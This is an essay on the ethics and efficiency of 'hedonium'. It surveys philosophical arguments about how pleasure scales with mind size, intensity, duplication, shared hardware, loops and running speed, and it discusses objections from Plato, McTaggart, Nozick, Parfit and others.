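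Nobody knows what the exponent is. *On moral scaling laws* considers how a mind's moral importance might grow with its size. Every combination of parts with different roles might contribute to experience. With two kinds of parts, doubling the number of each would produce four times as many pairs, so the exponent would be 2. But if the number of interactions grew with the fifth power of size, a brain 100 times larger would have ten billion times as many, and each might matter less than in the smaller brain. The exponent could then be much lower, even below 1.

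*Is brain size morally relevant* gives arguments on both sides. Splitting a brain in half could create two individuals, which suggests that the whole brain already mattered about as much as two smaller ones, so the exponent would be roughly 1. But a few active pain neurons might feel like the worst thing in the world to a tiny brain. If pleasure works the same way, the exponent could be close to 0, and the builder should make the smallest minds that can feel anything.

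The model also assumes that the builder can count minds. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* discusses the idea that the citizens of China could act together as a single brain. The citizens would still be conscious, so if the larger brain were conscious too, it would contain other minds. The builder might then be able to have both one vast mind and a billion small ones.

### How much better the best experiences are

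A person's brain stays about the same size all day, but her pleasure may vary enormously. Forethought's essay quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the happiness that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Ten years contain about 316 million seconds, so if "a few seconds" means five, each was worth about 63 million ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade, but they think the quotations are still some evidence of how extreme the experiences were.

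Gómez-Emilsson and Percy tried to measure the intensity of pleasure and pain with a survey. They hypothesize that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that intense experiences are too common for policymakers to ignore. In 2019, they recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They asked each person to recall their two most intense pleasures and two most intense pains, rate them from 0 to 10, and then say how many times more intense the top experience was than the second.

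The survey's results exclude 13 of the 110 responses, which likely came from bots or people who weren't answering seriously. Over half of the remaining respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The median ratio was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Among the 77 people in the cleaned pleasure data, the middle half of the ratios ran from 1.5 to 3.5, and the highest was 99.

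Seven steps of this size would give a range of more than 100 to 1, since doubling something seven times multiplies it by 128. But the survey didn't cover mild or average experiences, so it provides no direct evidence that the lower steps exist. If extreme experiences are rare, the gap between someone's two best experiences is probably larger than the gaps further down.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The survey answers looked more like the simulations that used a distribution with many extreme values than those that used a normal distribution. But the researchers rescaled all the results to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the comparison tests how the ratios were spread out, not how large they were.

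People may also be bad at answering this kind of question. In the pleasure data, seven people gave a ratio between 0 and 1, which would literally mean their second most intense pleasure was more intense than the first. Others may have exaggerated or misremembered. The ratios also don't fit the 0 to 10 ratings very well, because the median ratings of 9.6 for the most intense pleasure and 8.5 for the next suggest a ratio of only about 1.13.

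Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that people squeeze a wide range of experiences into the top of the scale because they run out of numbers. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that treating the steps on happiness scales as equal is reasonable for now, although more research would help. Both could be right about different parts of the scale, since Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think the steps may be roughly equal up to 8 or 9.

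Even the smaller differences would matter to a builder. A brain probably uses about as much energy in its best minute as in any other, so a minute with twice the pleasure is about twice as efficient. This would also be a reason to look for better ways of organising a mind before changing its size. But the survey can't show how pleasure changes with size, because it compares moments in the same person's life.

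### Whether pleasure and pain cost the same

Judging whether a future with both hedonium and dolorium would be good on balance requires comparing pleasure with pain, which a builder who makes only hedonium never has to do. Shulman guessed that H equals D, meaning that a joule yields as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium. He reasoned that pleasure and pain probably need the same mental machinery, such as memory, which should increase the energy needed to produce either.

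He thinks our own experience is misleading here. A deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while mating once gives it only a chance of having some. It was therefore adaptive for the pain of injury to be stronger than the pleasure of sex, but a designer doesn't have to copy the imbalance.

Tomasik also finds pleasure and pain fairly symmetric in principle. Pain makes an animal less likely to repeat what it did and makes it want the experience to stop. Pleasure does the reverse. Both can leave strong memories and make it hard to think about anything else. Some of their hormonal effects aren't opposites, but Tomasik doubts that these effects are the main reason suffering is bad or happiness is good.

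In the comments under Shulman's post, gwern objected that there are far more ways for a body to be dying than to be healthy, so there may also be more painful mental states than pleasant ones. Stimulating nerves easily produces horrific pain, while pleasure seems much harder to induce. If pleasant states are physically more ordered than painful ones, they should take more resources to create and maintain.

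Shulman replied that this is true of evolved animals because evolution attached pain to injury and malfunction, and a working body is more ordered than a broken one. Animals also benefit from nerves that detect heat or pressure directly, whereas good things are harder to identify. Artificial minds needn't be built in either of these ways. A program could feel pleasure when its hardware was damaged and pain when the hardware worked perfectly.

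gwern then argued that if artificial minds care about the outside world and have accurate information about it, making them happy requires making the world go the way they want. That would use a lot of resources, but it applies only to minds whose happiness depends on the truth about their surroundings. A hedonist could just give them a pleasant illusion, or a pleasure that isn't about anything. Shulman's answer therefore seems good enough to show that pleasure need not cost more than pain, but it doesn't show that the two cost exactly the same.

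Whether H equals D may also depend on where pleasure stops and pain begins. Tomasik considers a learning program whose rewards range from 0 to 1. If 0.5 is neutral, its greatest possible pleasure and pain are equally large. If 0.8 is neutral, its greatest pain (0.8) is four times as large as its greatest pleasure (0.2) for the same computation. If 1 is neutral, it can never feel pleasure. In such a simple program, the choice of neutral point seems arbitrary.

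Knutsson objects that Shulman never says what one unit of pleasure or pain is. Shulman supports his guess by appealing to the choices agents make and the "quantity of neuron-equivalents involved". But comparing the neurons needed for equal amounts of pleasure and pain requires already knowing when the amounts are equal. Knutsson adds that H and D leave out the cost of making the hardware and software. Dolorium might be cheaper or easier to make even if both kinds of matter ran equally efficiently.

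Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, asks why anyone should start by assuming symmetry between pleasure and suffering. On some views that go back to Epicurus, a mind can feel nothing better than a complete absence of disturbance. If so, hedonium would be whichever undisturbed mind takes the fewest resources to produce, and there would be no bliss beyond that to weigh against torture. Most hedonists would reply that some experiences are better than merely being untroubled, as Russell and Dostoevsky evidently thought.

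Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, argues that pleasure and pain are different types of experience, not opposite ends of one scale. They depend on partly different brain areas, and bad feelings seem to affect people's well-being more than good ones. He cites an estimate that it takes about 3.14 units of positive feeling to balance one unit of negative feeling. But this imbalance could just be a result of evolution. The philosopher James Griffin also suggested that researchers could adjust the scale so that what they had called three units of pleasure became one.

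Shriver mainly argues that suffering always involves wanting it to stop, while people can enjoy something without wanting it to continue. This may be a good reason to doubt that pleasure and pain matter in the same way, but it doesn't suggest that pleasure takes more resources to produce. If pain always needs a desire and pleasure doesn't, the builder can leave desire out of hedonium, so pleasure might take fewer resources.

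### A future with both

Suppose a civilisation uses a share x of its resources for hedonium and the rest for dolorium. On the total view, its net value per unit of resources is xH − (1 − x)D, which is positive when

x > D / (H + D).

If hedonium and dolorium are equally efficient (H = D), the future is good on balance as long as more than half the resources go to hedonium. If dolorium is three times as efficient, hedonium needs more than 75% of the resources, and if it is ten times as efficient, hedonium needs about 91%.

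Some people also give a unit of pain more moral weight than a unit of pleasure. If they count pain three times as heavily, they too will want hedonium to have more than 75% of the resources, even if H equals D. Knutsson objects to classifying utilitarians by the trade-offs they would make between hedonium and dolorium, because two people might give different answers either from different values or from disagreement about energy efficiency.

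Tomasik imagines a button that would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and bliss about equally intense. If pain and pleasure count equally, someone should press it. Tomasik thinks they obviously shouldn't, because nothing that happens to the other two compensates the one in agony. A person in such agony might give up any amount of future happiness to make it stop. He acknowledges that someone in extreme bliss might likewise accept any amount of future suffering to prolong it, and that there is no impartial point of view from which to settle the matter.

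If good things can add only so much value, even a tiny amount of dolorium can matter. Forethought's essay describes views that add up good and bad things separately, limit each total, and then combine them. Suppose that one solar system of happy people gets more than halfway to the upper limit, and that bad things work the same way. A civilisation that filled 10²² solar systems with good things, except for one filled with bad things, would then lose more than half of the value it could have had. On the total view, that one system would make almost no difference.

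Hedonium and dolorium might also tend to appear together. One commenter under Shulman's post pointed out that if a powerful group wanted to produce hedonium, its rivals could threaten to make dolorium unless it gave them resources. If nobody powerful cared about pleasure or pain, there would be little reason to make either. A future with more hedonium might therefore also have more dolorium, and its pleasure minus its pain could be much smaller than its pleasure alone. Another commenter asked whether threats of torture would be more common than promises of pleasure. A rival could also offer to make more hedonium in exchange for resources, and both sides would then have a reason to avoid making dolorium.

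## Whether copies, loops and shared hardware add pleasure

A billion copies of the best design would produce a billion times as much pleasure as one copy only if repeating an experience adds to the total amount of experience. If it doesn't, the extra copies add no pleasure, and repeating one good second for a year produces only a second of pleasure. Someone could also accept that a billion identical pleasures exist and think the last is worth less than the first, but that is a separate claim about value.

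### One experience or two?

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two atom-for-atom identical brains, each of which would produce a certain experience if the other didn't exist. Duplication is the thesis that when both exist, there are two distinct but identical streams of experience. Unification is the thesis that there is only one experience, produced by both brains. Both theses concern the number of experiences, not the number of persons. One person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share a single experience.

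Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by pointing out what Unification implies. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. On Unification, the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to avoid making it. Torturing someone would also add no pain if a brain in exactly the resulting state already existed elsewhere.

Such a brain may well exist. Bostrom says the universe is quite likely infinite, and that random processes have some chance of producing a brain in any possible state. If so, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever anyone does. On Unification, making blissful human minds would then add no pleasure and anaesthetics would prevent no pain, because every possible human experience would exist anyway.

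Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. The radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In a universe large enough to contain every possible observation, a few scientists measure it as 3.1 by chance. If every copy of an experience counts, accurate readings vastly outnumber mistaken ones, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence that the temperature is about 2.7. Under Unification, each precise experience of taking a reading exists only once, so readings of 2.7 are presumably no more common than readings of 3.1.

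Bostrom objects that if Unification is true, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34. A defender can reply that no brain stops doing anything, because many brains can produce a single experience, just as one novel can exist in many printed copies. This makes Unification less odd, but it doesn't explain why a second brain in pain would be bad.

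The defender can add that a copied brain would soon receive slightly different signals from its surroundings. Its pain would then count as a new pain even on Unification, which is a good reason not to make the copy. But in an infinite universe, that slightly different pain already exists too.

The defender might also give each experience more weight when more brains have it. Causing pain would then matter again, and most of the weight would go to experiences of accurate readings. But one pain shared by two brains would count exactly as much as two pains. Bostrom suggests that part of what Duplication means may be what it implies for ethics and evidence, so he could say that this defender has in effect accepted it.

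An infinite universe is also a problem for anyone who combines Duplication with the total view. If infinitely many beings already feel pleasure, a galaxy of hedonium would create new pleasure, but the total would be infinite with or without it.

The only explicit opinion Bostrom found in the literature was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff's, which favoured Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same signals. Someone swaps small parts between them until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, you never seem to move across the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that, at every moment, each lump of brain matter can have its own experience. The case may raise a puzzle about where a person is, but it doesn't show that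 there is only one experience.

### How different a copy would have to be

On Unification, a second perfect copy adds nothing, but a copy whose experience differs in some trivial way counts in full, and such differences would be easy to arrange. Suppose the experience of a butterfly on a marigold has 127 details that can each take two forms, such as whether a petal has a spot. The details can combine in 2¹²⁷ ways, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸, enough to give a different experience to each of the 10³⁸ minds that the Virgo Supercluster might be able to run.

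On Unification, a difference between copies matters only if it is part of their experience, such as a spot on a petal that the butterfly sees. An online post, *Moral patienthood of simulated minds allows uncountabe infinity of value*, points out that a rule that only unique minds count would be easy to get around. A program could give each mind a name based on its address in the computer, and insert the name whenever the mind's answers appear on a screen. The names wouldn't make the minds count separately on Unification, because the minds would still feel exactly the same.

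The smallest minds would run out of distinct experiences first. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have only 1,024 possible patterns. If what a network feels at any moment depends only on its pattern, ten-neuron networks can have at most 1,024 different momentary experiences, and some of those may not be pleasant. A network would need at least 127 such neurons to have 10³⁸ patterns. If Unification is true, the builder therefore has a reason to make minds slightly larger, but not nearly as large as a human brain.

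It is hard to believe that one spot on a petal could double the amount of pleasure in the world. Duplication avoids this jump, because the second butterfly's pleasure counts with or without the spot.

### Slicing a computer in half

If Duplication is true, one experience must become two at some point. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind and its virtual surroundings. An engineer pictures a plane running lengthwise through every wire, which changes nothing. She then slides a thin sheet of insulation into each plane and does the same for the other components. Finally, she moves the two halves apart.

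Moving two circuits that are already insulated from each other can't create a mind, so the second experience must appear when she inserts the insulation. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed through the lower half. Afterwards, each half of the computer would respond to its own inputs if they differed, though in fact they never do.

If this is right, making a computer's wires thicker adds no pleasure, but slicing them in half doubles it. In Bostrom's example, each half gets as much current as the original computer had. But he also stipulates that signal strength plays no role in the computation. If each half could run on half the current, the builder would get twice the pleasure from the same energy. The builder should then keep slicing until the wires are as thin as they can be and still work.

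The engineer could also insulate the computer one part at a time. If she doubles each logic gate but joins the outputs again immediately, there is still only one experience, because a single gate is far too simple to produce one. As the separate stretches of circuitry get longer, one eventually becomes complex enough to produce an experience by itself. According to Bostrom, a fragment of the original experience then exists twice.

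### Fractions of an experience

Suppose instead that the engineer inserts insulation everywhere at once, but it is so thin that signals sometimes get through. There is one computer if they always get through and two if they never do. Bostrom argues that when they get through only sometimes, there could be a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78.

His argument also applies to a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose every logic gate has a built-in 99% chance of giving the right output. A run of 1,000 operations is then free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts. During an error-free run, the computer passes through the same states as a reliable one. Those states produce an experience if the gates are perfectly reliable, but not if the gates' outputs are completely random, because the sequence is then only a coincidence.

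Bostrom thinks it is implausible that the experience disappears suddenly when the gates become very slightly less reliable. He concludes that the amount of experience decreases, without the experience becoming fainter or losing any of its parts, so a system might contain 0.85 of an experience. There would be less pleasure in the same sense that one blissful mind has less pleasure than two, and the mind would not notice any change.

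Whether the computer produces the full experience depends on why its gates are unreliable. If each gate has a reliable core that random faults sometimes disable, a run with no faults produces the full experience. If some gates fail but happen to give the right output, Bostrom thinks the computer has only mimicked the computation.

Someone could reply that there is no fact about whether an experience occurs in the intermediate cases. Bostrom answers that fractions could then be a useful way to make our concept of a mind more precise. But even if the amount of experience changes gradually, his argument doesn't determine whether gates that are 99% reliable produce 0.85 of an experience or 0.2. If a builder halved the energy used by choosing less reliable gates, the first figure would mean more experience per unit of energy and the second would mean less.

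### Minds that share machinery

The AI in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* might save resources by letting several minds share most of their machinery. Suppose a mind needs 100 units of machinery, and a builder runs 100 minds that share 90 units and have 10 private units each. The total is 90 + (100 × 10) = 1,090 units, whereas 100 separate minds would need 10,000. How much pleasure the builder gets depends on how many experiences the shared system contains:

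| What is true of the shared system | Number of experiences | Experiences per 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Each private part can support its own experience | 100 | 9.17 |
| The amount of experience is proportional to the machinery | 10.9 | 1.00 |
| The private parts are too simple to add experiences | 1 | 0.09 |
| Minds can't share machinery and still be conscious | 0 | 0 |

Separate minds produce one experience per 100 units, so a shared system that uses 1,090 units is more efficient only if it contains more than 10.9 experiences. Bostrom's test for partly insulated circuits is whether the separate part would produce an experience if it existed by itself. By that test, minds can share the machinery that supplies their scenery, but each needs its own copy of whatever produces the pleasure. If the separate parts contain only different memories or names, the system uses 1,090 units to produce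 one pleasure.

Clusters of graphics chips that run language models already share machinery in a similar way, because they often interweave the computations for many replies. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks how many minds such a cluster would contain if each computation would be conscious when run alone. Shiller thinks it is coherent to answer either that there are many interwoven minds or that there is at most one, and that it isn't clear how to decide between these answers. Elsewhere, Shiller discusses a definition on which a system's components must belong mainly to that system. If consciousness required this, minds that shared most of their machinery might feel nothing.

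### When there is no definite number of minds

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue that the number of minds in a system may not be a definite whole number. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, as when someone tastes a cake and remembers a village at the same moment. They adapt a case from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, in which two conscious brains join one nerve connection at a time until they form a single subject. Either a single connection turns two subjects into one, or for part of the process the number of subjects is neither exactly two nor exactly one.

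Schwitzgebel and Nelson think it would be surprising if one tiny connection made such a big difference. Most theories of consciousness give no reason to expect it. For example, a global workspace could broadcast to all of a brain's other processes, 85% of them, or just over half. Integrated information theory is an exception, since it always yields a whole number of subjects, but it implies that a tiny change in structure can greatly change that number.

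Many people find it inconceivable that there could be one and a half subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that trying to imagine what this would be like involves a contradiction, because we would have to bring together in our own minds experiences that are not fully together.

In another of Schwitzgebel and Nelson's examples, a computer in orbit controls 200 robots, each with its own processors. The whole system might be one subject if there are enough links between them, or 201 subjects if there are very few. They doubt that "101 subjects" would be a good description of a case halfway between.

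The total amount of pleasure could be definite even if the number of subjects is not. Suppose each of the 201 parts uses one unit of computation. If pleasure is proportional to computation, the total is 201 units however many subjects there are. But if a subject's pleasure grows with the square root of its computation, 201 separate subjects have 201 units of pleasure in total and one large subject has about 14. In that case, if the number of subjects is indeterminate, the total is too.

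The problem is bigger if there is no fact about whether a system feels anything. Suppose a billion tiny devices are borderline cases of consciousness, and each would have 10 units of pleasure if it were conscious. The total is then indeterminate between 0 and 10 billion, and no further research could settle it. The builder should still prefer a design that definitely yields 12 billion units, but can't say whether the devices are better than a design that yields 4 billion. If each device were instead exactly 0.3 of a subject, the builder could add up the pleasure as usual and get 3 billion.

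It is also hard to count pleasures that subjects share. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine two fields of experience that have a million experiences in common. One also contains a green dot and the other a red dot. If a builder treated these as two subjects and counted every pleasure once for each subject, adding the dots would nearly double the total. It seems more sensible to count each shared pleasure once. But if two otherwise separate minds shared only the taste of a cake, each might enjoy it in its own way, and there would then be two pleasures from one taste.

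Counting everything that might be a mind doesn't avoid these problems. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* estimates that the atoms in the observable universe form about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ systems, most of them absurd, such as half of one person's brain together with half of someone else's. The paper still counts whichever individuals stand out most clearly. A builder can make counting easier by choosing units that are clearly conscious and well insulated from each other, but would then give up most of the savings from shared machinery.

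### A year made of one second

A loop makes copies in time. One second of bliss repeated for a year runs about 31.5 million times. Unification, as Bostrom describes it, applies to identical brain states anywhere in space and time, so the whole loop would contain only one second of pleasure. By contrast, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" experience as one, even on the same computer. On their view, the loop contains a year of pleasure.

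Pleasure in the loop may add up over a year even though the mind in it never feels the year go by. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, considers a mind that can't remember anything from even a second ago. Sometimes it is in pain for one minute and sometimes for two. Two minutes of pain are surely worse, even though the mind can't tell the difference.

Mogensen adds that even people may never experience a whole minute at once. On the usual view, we are aware of only a short stretch of time at any moment, typically less than a second. If so, a year of ordinary happiness also consists of short experiences. We can remember the earlier ones, but they would still have happened if we had forgotten them.

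However, a loop could be too short to produce pleasure. Mogensen describes an experiment suggesting that the brain updates what we see about every 450 milliseconds, although not everyone finds this kind of evidence persuasive. If a pleasant experience takes that long to form, a loop that restarted every 100 milliseconds might never produce one.

### Running a mind faster or slower

Bostrom and Shulman claim that running the same computation in half the time produces the same amount of experience. A faster computer would then produce more pleasure per hour but the same amount per run. Many people find this plausible because they think the length that matters is how long an experience feels to the subject. Mogensen argues that no good account of felt duration supports this view.

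Some people who have been in car accidents report that time seemed to slow down. According to one account, this happens when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. But racing thoughts alone don't make a pain worse, and Mogensen expects that they don't make a pleasure better either.

On another account, experience comes in frames, like a film, and feels longer when there are more of them. Extra frames might add pleasure if they filled unconscious gaps between existing frames. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, filling all the gaps multiplies the pleasure by at most 1 + y/x. With frames of 20 milliseconds and gaps of 60, the pleasure could at most quadruple. Mogensen points out that even then, the extra frames would matter only because pleasure filled more clock time.

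Simulations seem to offer a better argument for felt duration. Mogensen imagines researchers recording all of a woman's brain activity over her life, then simulating it at different speeds after her death. One simulation takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Both simulated women have the same experiences in the same order, and neither can tell how fast her computer is running. It is natural to conclude that their experiences are equally good for them.

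Mogensen replies that to call the two lives indistinguishable, we have to decide which moments to compare. If we compare moments at the same clock time, the women are usually having different experiences. If we compare moments at the same stage of each life, we have already assumed that clock time doesn't matter. If we allow any way of matching moments, then for a mind without memory, an unchanging one-second pain would be indistinguishable from a two-second one. Each moment t in the shorter pain would match moment 2t in the longer one, yet the longer pain is worse.

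This is a good reply to the argument from indistinguishability, but it doesn't show that slowing a computer down creates more experience. At a fixed speed, two seconds of pain also require twice as much computation as one, and that may be why they are worse. Mogensen doesn't claim to have shown that clock time matters, and allows that neither clock time nor felt time might matter in itself.

The answer would make a big difference to the builder. Suppose a one-second loop uses the same energy per run at any speed, and the builder leaves it running for a year:

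| Speed | Energy used | Pleasure if clock time counts | Pleasure if each run counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1,000 times faster | 1,000 | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 times slower | 0.001 | 1 year | About 9 hours |

If clock time counts, the slow computer produces 1,000 times as much pleasure per unit of energy as the normal one. The builder should then run hedonium as slowly as possible, perhaps with a year between steps of the computation. It is hard to believe that a mind would feel bliss throughout that year while its computer did nothing. If each run counts equally, all three speeds produce the same pleasure per unit of energy, and the builder can use whichever speed suits the hardware.

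## Whether pleasure outside a life is worth producing

If a builder could produce pleasure without producing anything worth calling a life, and every copy added to the total amount of pleasure, a hedonist who accepts the total view should want as many copies as possible. Many people would think something had gone wrong, and philosophers have discussed similar reactions since long before anyone imagined hedonium.

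### The mollusc and the oysters

In Plato's *Philebus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925), Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would be willing to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without intelligence, memory, knowledge or true opinions. Protarchus couldn't remember having enjoyed anything, think that he was enjoying himself now, or work out that he would enjoy himself later. He would be living the life of an oyster or some other mollusc. Protarchus is speechless, and soon agrees that nobody would want such a life.

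Socrates assumes that *the* good must be sufficient, so that anyone who has it needs nothing more. He applies the same test to a life of wisdom without pleasure, and Protarchus rejects that too, saying that everyone would prefer a mixture of the two. But this shows at most that pleasure isn't the only good thing, because a mixed life could be better than the mollusc's even if the mollusc's life were very good.

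It also may not matter that the mollusc doesn't know it is enjoying itself. In *The Individualism of Value*, McTaggart (1908) points out that a conscious state can have value without its subject knowing that it does, and gives a kitten's happiness as an example. A kitten presumably doesn't think about whether it is enjoying itself either.

McTaggart later compared a million years of the best human life with an "oyster-like" life that had very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain (Kraut 2017, *Oysters and Experience Machines*). He concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and eventually a million times better.

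Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, asks you to imagine that you are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers you either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will be successful, cheerful and popular, and will die at 77. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like someone floating very drunk in a warm bath, but its pleasure will never fade and it can live for as long as you like. If Haydn gets a million times as much pleasure a day as the oyster, the oyster will overtake him in total pleasure after 77 million years, but many people would still choose Haydn's life.

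*Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* defends choosing the oyster, with an argument adapted from the philosopher Michael Huemer. To see how the argument works, compare three lives:

| Life | Years and pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 77 years at 100 units a year | 7,700 |
| B | 77 years at 101 units a year, then a million years at 0.01 | 17,777 |
| C | 1,000,077 years at 0.02 units a year | about 20,000 |

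B seems better than A, Haydn's life, because it improves every year of A and adds more good years. C, the oyster's life, seems better than B, because it has more pleasure in total and on average, and spreads it more evenly. So the oyster's life must be better than Haydn's.

A reader replied that this only shows that several plausible claims can't all be true. Someone who is surer about Haydn than about the comparison between B and C can reject that comparison. This is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it has to say that C is no better than B even though C contains more pleasure on every measure. They must therefore think that Haydn's 77 years contain something that extra pleasure can't replace.

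Kraut offers several explanations of what that might be, or of why the oyster's life never becomes as good as a human's. An oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts, so perhaps it has one good now and another later, but no growing total. Its pleasures might also stop being good for it after a while, or add less and less value, so that the total never passes some limit. Kraut prefers to say that the best human goods belong to a higher order, and that enough of them are better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure. Similarly, he says, a student who writes a few A papers is a better student than one who writes any number of C papers.

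These explanations are less effective against hedonium. A builder can add up pleasure across many minds, so no single mind's total needs to grow. Even if one oyster can enjoy only a limited amount of good, the builder can make more oysters. Kraut thinks we know that human goods are superior because we have experienced both those goods and mildly pleasant tastes. Similarly, under Mill's test for "higher" pleasures, which Crisp discusses, one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both would not give it up for any amount of the other. Nobody has experienced both philosophy and hedonium, so nobody is qualified to apply the test.

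### Contact with reality

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described an "experience machine" that can give a person any experience they choose while their body floats in a tank. Nozick thought we would not plug in, and gave three reasons, which Kraut quotes. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone in the tank is an "indeterminate blob". We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

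The machine and the oysters test different things, though they are often discussed together as objections to hedonism. Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* describes a choice that tests something else, between a hundred years of extremely high quality (the Century of Ecstasy) and an endless life in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes (the Drab Eternity).

| Case | Pleasure at each moment | Length | What is missing |
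|---|---|---|---|
| Plato's mollusc | The greatest there is | A normal life | Memory, foresight and judgement |
| McTaggart's and Crisp's oysters | Slight or mild | As long as it takes | Almost everything except mild pleasure |
| Parfit's Drab Eternity | Barely enough to make life worth living | Forever | The best things in life |
| Nozick's machine | Whatever the user wants | A normal life | Contact with reality |

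Plato's mollusc is the closest to a stripped-down mind, because it has intense pleasure and little else. The oysters and the Drab Eternity are relevant if mild pleasure takes the least energy to produce. If a builder can run an oyster on less than a millionth of the energy that Haydn uses, oysters will produce more pleasure per joule. But if hedonium is intense, people who prefer the Century of Ecstasy to the Drab Eternity might also prefer hedonium to an ordinary human life. Parfit had more than intensity in mind, though. He counted creative work, the experience of beauty and the best relationships between people among the best things in life, and hedonium might have none of them.

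The experience machine is a problem for hedonists whether they want to build hedonium or simulated lives. Someone inside the machine can have memories, plans and apparent friends, and can seem to live a complete life. The thought experiment therefore gives no special reason to prefer happy simulated castaways to hedonium if the castaways only imagine their friends. By contrast, simulated people who meet each other would have real friends, even though their surroundings would be simulated.

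Part of the reaction to the machine may also concern consent. Carlsmith imagines Phoebe, a physicist who has formally refused to enter an experience machine. A neighbour who has come to believe that only pleasure and pain matter kidnaps her and puts her in one anyway. Carlsmith objects that this violates her will, whether or not the machine makes her life worse. Creating a new blissful mind does not override anyone's refusal.

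Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, describes a minimal version of the experience machine, which would reproduce the rest of your life exactly, except that one disappointing strawberry you would have eaten at 70 would taste amazing. A duplicate would take your place, so nobody would miss you. Kriegel says most people would still stay out. He also compares Shakespeare with a Sisyphus who grins as he pushes his rock uphill and feels just as fulfilled. Kriegel would choose Shakespeare's life even if Sisyphus got an extra second with another wonderful strawberry.

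This suggests people care about more than pleasure, but a strawberry is a tiny reward. Someone could give up one strawberry to keep in touch with reality and still think a billion years of ecstasy would be worth more than that contact. Anyone deciding whether to build hedonium needs to know how much contact with reality is worth, not just whether it is worth something.

Kraut objects to hedonism but not to the experience machine. He thinks that well-being consists entirely of good experiences, and that a life inside the machine could be as good as one that feels the same outside. But he thinks pleasure is only one part of a good experience. If you were looking forward to hearing a famous orchestra and someone gave you the pleasure of the concert without the sound, you would be very disappointed. He compares pleasure to a spice, which a good dinner may need but which isn't the only thing that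 makes it taste good. By this standard, a builder who produces the pleasure of music without the music leaves out the other things that make the experience good.

Kriegel gives another reason to think that experience matters apart from pleasure. Suppose you expected to lose all consciousness, and then learned that you would lose only the pleasantness and unpleasantness of your experiences. You could still smell coffee, remember a panda and solve a puzzle, but you wouldn't enjoy any of it. Kriegel thinks this news would be a great relief, though it should make no difference if only pleasure and pain matter. Yet he would also choose 900 years of bliss over an eternity of experiences without pleasure, so he thinks pleasure is worth a great deal.

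In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) argues that nothing can benefit people unless it changes how their experiences feel. If fame could benefit someone who never knew about it, he says, it could also benefit the dead, but Vincent van Gogh's success after his death didn't make his life any less unfortunate. Anyone who thinks posthumous success makes a life go better will reject this argument, and Bramble admits that it isn't decisive. Even if it works, Kraut could accept it, because it shows only that experiences matter. Bramble assumes without argument that they matter only for their pleasure and pain, and the case for stripping everything except pleasure out of a mind depends on that assumption.

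### If the best design were a butterfly

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* argues that pleasure can't be the only thing that fundamentally matters. If it were, and a butterfly sipping nectar were the most efficient source of pleasure, the best future would repeat that one moment throughout the universe. The essay holds that this would not be the best future.

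The essay compares pleasure with gross domestic product (GDP). GDP usually rises when people become better off, so a government might use it as a guide. But someone who says that GDP is what really matters, and then agrees that nobody should increase it when doing so would make people worse off, has admitted that something else matters more. Pointing out that GDP and welfare rarely diverge doesn't undo that admission. In the same way, anyone who would not want the butterfly universe can't defend hedonism by arguing that butterflies are an inefficient source of pleasure.

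A hedonist might say that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness requires something like a human life. The essay replies that the hedonist's support for human lives would then depend on a factual claim they could be wrong about. It compares this to a case where God promises extra resources to anyone who uses them to make happy, flesh-and-blood people. Human lives would then be the best way to produce pleasure, but only because of the promise. People who want the future to contain lives should therefore say that lives matter, rather than hope that some fact about brains will lead to the same result.

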